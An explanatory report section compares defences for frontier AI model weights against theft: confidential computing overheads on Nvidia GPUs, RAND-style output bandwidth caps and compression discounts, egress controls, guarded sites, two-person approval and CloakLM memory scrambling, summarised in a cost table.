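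## What does it cost, and how does it compare with other protections?

Developers can buy confidential computing now, while a weight module is probably several years away. On Nvidia's newer GPUs, a carefully tuned service loses about 1–3% of its throughput, the number of tokens it produces per second across all users. A service running standard software can lose more than a third. Benchmarks don't measure the time engineers spend working around disabled tools, which may matter more to a developer than a 3% loss.

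### The slowdown on Blackwell

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each workload twice on one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks, first with the processor and GPU protections on and then with them off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting low overheads, but they also published unfavorable results.

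| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned | 8 | About 3% of throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | 4 | 1.5% of throughput |
| Qwen2.5-72B, tuned | 1 | Usually about 1% of throughput or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% of throughput |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | Each step takes 13% longer |
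| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | Each step takes 24% longer |

A developer can make up for lost throughput by adding hardware. A service that needs 10,000 GPUs without protection would need about 10,300 if protection reduced throughput by 3%, and about 16,400 if it reduced throughput by 39%.

The GPUs do their arithmetic at almost full speed in confidential mode. Most of the loss comes from the encrypted connections around them. The processor sends the GPU a stream of commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each. In a test with a small model, the software sent about 185 commands in each step, which produces one token for every request in progress:

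185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Confidential computing cut throughput by a third because the delay it added to each step was large relative to the 4.5 milliseconds a step took without it. This delay stays the same when the GPU handles more requests per step, so a busy service loses a smaller share of its throughput.

Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of commands as a CUDA graph, which is sent to the GPU as a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the time for a protected step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the unprotected time.

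The large loss on Qwen3-8B had a different cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of the loss by moving the copying to a separate worker program. They built this fix themselves because the standard releases did not yet include it.

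Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced the links' bandwidth by about 11–18% in direct tests, and software can't remove this overhead. Most of this traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt, so the percentage loss in throughput is smaller when answers are longer. With 1,024-token prompts, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput when generating 256-token answers, but about 1% when generating 2,048-token answers. These were single runs, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points. Using fewer GPUs reduces the traffic, and four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as eight because this model uses only 6 billion of its parameters for each token.

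These results don't establish the overhead for the largest models. The server's eight GPUs have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, slightly less than Kimi K3's weights alone require. A model of that size needs several servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They expect it to be a problem because in confidential mode a GPU can't exchange data directly with the network card. The data has to pass through the processors at both ends over the slower encrypted path. An emerging standard called TDISP would allow direct transfers, but the hardware and drivers they used did not yet support it.

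Results for the previous generation of GPUs vary more. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* reported a loss of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured losses of 15% and 17.5% on two small models. (They report these as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed.) The first token also took 22–28% longer to arrive. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes, so part of the loss may come from software that engineers could fix. They suggest that developers with similar servers start by reserving 15–25% extra capacity.

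### Costs that benchmarks leave out

When a protected service runs slowly, engineers have fewer ways to find out why. Nvidia's profiling tools stop tracing the GPU in confidential mode because a detailed trace could leak protected data. The usual GPU timers also become unreliable. Asad and Grunseid found that the timers could return negative durations. Unreliable timings also mislead software that times several versions of an operation to choose the fastest.

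Asad and Grunseid had a related problem, in which earlier programs sometimes left a GPU in a faulty state that looked like a performance loss from encryption. One early run showed a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, and they had to restart the machine before each test to get reliable results. An operations team could spend days diagnosing a fault like this, since it can't examine the GPU in the usual way.

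Updates also take longer, because the developer has to review and approve each new version of the serving program. AI serving software changes quickly, and a developer that makes its own speed improvements has to add them to every new release and audit the result. If it skips releases to save work, it may miss security fixes.

Some methods of making inference cheaper work badly or not at all in confidential mode, because it slows down the connections they depend on. Large services often use one group of servers to read prompts and another to write the answers, which requires fast transfers between the groups. Another method saves GPU memory by moving part of the model or its working data to the CPU's memory.

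The limited choice of suppliers can be the largest drawback. A developer that wants on-chip protection currently has to use Nvidia's GPUs with processors from Intel or AMD. If 40% of its capacity is on Google's and Amazon's chips, restricting its best model to protected GPUs means it can't use that 40% for the model, a much larger loss than a 3% slowdown. It also has less bargaining power over prices.

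### Limiting how much data can leave

An output rate limit relies on model weights being large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. The limit can therefore still work after an intruder breaks into the server and finds the plaintext weights.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy it in:

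8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

For SL4, RAND suggests that the total output over a year should not exceed a small share of the weights' size, for example 5%. For one terabyte, that is 50 gigabytes a year. Spread evenly, the rate is:

(50,000,000,000 × 8) / 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 12,700 bits per second

At this rate, copying the whole file would take 20 years. RAND wants hardware, such as cables that can carry only a little data, to enforce the limit, because an intruder might change a limit set in software. RAND also says that choosing the right percentage will take more research.

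A large public service could not operate under this cap. Suppose it sends a million tokens a second at four bytes each. Its normal output would add up to one terabyte in:

1,000,000,000,000 / 4,000,000 = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

Customers need about 2,500 times the capped rate, which allows only about 400 tokens a second. Compressing the text would help, but not nearly enough. The developer could instead cap the connection at the rate its customers need. An intruder who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic, to avoid disrupting the service, would then need about 290 days to copy them out.

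Strict output caps suit internal systems better, because researchers often need only a summary of a result. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes a physical cap the last line of defence around its weight enclaves. To reduce the output, they suggest removing the model's written reasoning from answers, or having the model write a short plan for weaker models outside the enclaves to carry out. They say the approach fails if the necessary output isn't much smaller than the weights, and the developer then needs other controls.

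A bandwidth cap does not protect a decryption key, because a 256-bit key would pass through RAND's example cap in about a fiftieth of a second. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the encrypted weights can be in ordinary cloud storage, outside any capped area, so a thief could copy them at full speed and then need only the key. A developer that combines the two protections should therefore keep the encrypted weights behind the cap as well, or ensure that the key can't leave the TEE.

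### Compression and partial theft

The calculations above assume that a thief needs the whole file, which RAND warns may be too optimistic. A model often works well with only four bits per weight, so a thief can discard much of the precision. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use different parts of their weights for different tokens, and RAND thinks even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous abilities.

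For a one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight, these two discounts have a large effect:

- the whole file: 1,000 gigabytes, or 20 years at 50 gigabytes a year
- the whole model at four bits per weight: 250 gigabytes, or five years
- a quarter of the four-bit version: 62.5 gigabytes, or 15 months

RAND therefore advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, and preferably smaller still. Dividing the size by ten lowers the 5% cap on this model to 5 gigabytes a year. Even that may be too high, since Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model 16-fold with little loss of ability.

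RAND's example output limits can also conflict. For systems where researchers can run any code, it suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. But 50 people each using its example quota of one gigabyte a month could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. A developer can avoid this by setting the total first and then dividing it among its staff.

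### The dispute over rate limits

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and cause severe disruption. The experts may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different systems. A cap that would barely affect a research cluster could shut down a popular chatbot. The critics' doubts about effectiveness are also reasonable, since nobody knows how far a stolen model could be shrunk and still be useful.

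Public services can combine a looser cap on outgoing data with checks on that data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which the server may send a message only in reply to a request, so an intruder inside the server can't start a transfer without outside help. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests putting a weaker model between the public and the most capable one. The weaker model writes the full answer and asks the stronger one questions that take very few bits to answer.

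Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outgoing traffic, in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. Its systems look for unusual bandwidth use and can block suspicious transfers. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It also found that introducing the controls forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which made it better at detecting intruders.

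The announcement gave no figures for the limits, so outsiders can't compare them with RAND's. Anthropic's plan also relied on noticing a theft in progress, but RAND's cap would slow a theft even if nobody noticed it.

### Guards and second approvers

Guarded sites protect against the physical attacks that chip makers treat as out of scope. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines. It also calls for frequent searches for intruders, perhaps hourly, and routine searches for unauthorized devices, perhaps monthly. At SL4, even two people together should need further approval to reach the machines. The SL5 draft adds shielding to block radio signals that might reveal secrets. Such buildings are expensive and take years to plan, and they don't stop someone who breaks in over the network.

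Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions is much cheaper, and it covers actions that a TEE permits, such as approving new code.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, propose a cheaper way to protect weights in a GPU's memory. Serving software normally places a model's weights in large, continuous blocks and in a predictable order, so a thief who obtains a raw copy of the memory can work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM disrupts this in three ways:

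- It loads the model's layers in random order.
- It scatters the 2-megabyte pages that hold the weights around the GPU's memory, and can reshuffle them later.
- It fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

The serving program keeps a map of the real locations, so the model runs normally. Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs with three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. They found no measurable slowdown in normal running, but frequent reshuffling reduced performance. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. If that rate held for a one-terabyte model, each start would take about 18 minutes longer.

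Researchers tested CloakLM by copying GPU memory and trying different orders of its pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. They also tested an attack that reads data passing between the processor and the GPU, but only in simulation and on a small network of a type used for image recognition.

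These tests show that CloakLM defeats two particular reconstruction methods. The weights remain unencrypted, and each page still holds millions of them in order. A thief with a complete copy could keep it until someone found a better way to reassemble the pages. Jain and colleagues say their goal is to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy.

CloakLM also relies on the host's operating system and hypervisor being secure, so it can't replace a TEE when the cloud operator or an intruder controls them. It is designed to protect against attackers outside that software, such as someone with a probe or another customer's machine on the same network. Jain and colleagues describe it as complementary to confidential computing, because it scrambles GPU memory that confidential computing protects only with access controls. But using both could be slow, because CloakLM raises traffic on the processor–GPU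 connection to about 30 gigabytes a second, and Asad and Grunseid measured a maximum of roughly 10 in confidential mode.

### What each measure stops when the others have failed

The verdicts in this table are an interpretation. They assume that the developer has set up each measure correctly.

| Measure | Attacker it can still stop | Attacker it does not stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | An intruder or administrator who controls the host | Someone who controls the keys or approved code, or can attack the chip | A small slowdown if tuned, harder debugging and few suppliers |
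| Strict output rate limit | A remote intruder who can already read the weights | Someone who carries out a drive or can replace the limiting hardware | Too little output for a large public service |
| Guarded and inspected site | A lone technician or outsider with a probe | A remote intruder, or the company that employs the guards | Buildings, guards and delays to repairs |
| Two-person approval | A dishonest employee acting alone, or a thief with one account | Two people working together, or someone who bypasses the system | Slower work |
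| CloakLM | Someone with a raw copy of GPU memory, at least for a time | Anyone who controls the host | Slower loading |

None of these measures stops a competitor from training a model on the service's answers.

Confidential computing adds most for its cost on rented Nvidia servers that run a finished model for the public. Those servers hold many plaintext copies of the weights, the cloud operator's staff and systems control the hosts, and the service sends out too much data for a strict cap on outbound traffic. The model-serving program also does the same job on every server, so one audit and one round of tuning can cover thousands of copies. The developer should still remove stray copies of the weights first.

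For research clusters, an isolated network or a strict output cap is usually a better first step than confidential computing, because researchers can keep most of their tools and change their code without a new audit each time. Training currently benefits least from confidential computing for the effort involved, since the measured slowdown is larger and nobody has published results for the thousands of GPUs that a frontier model requires.
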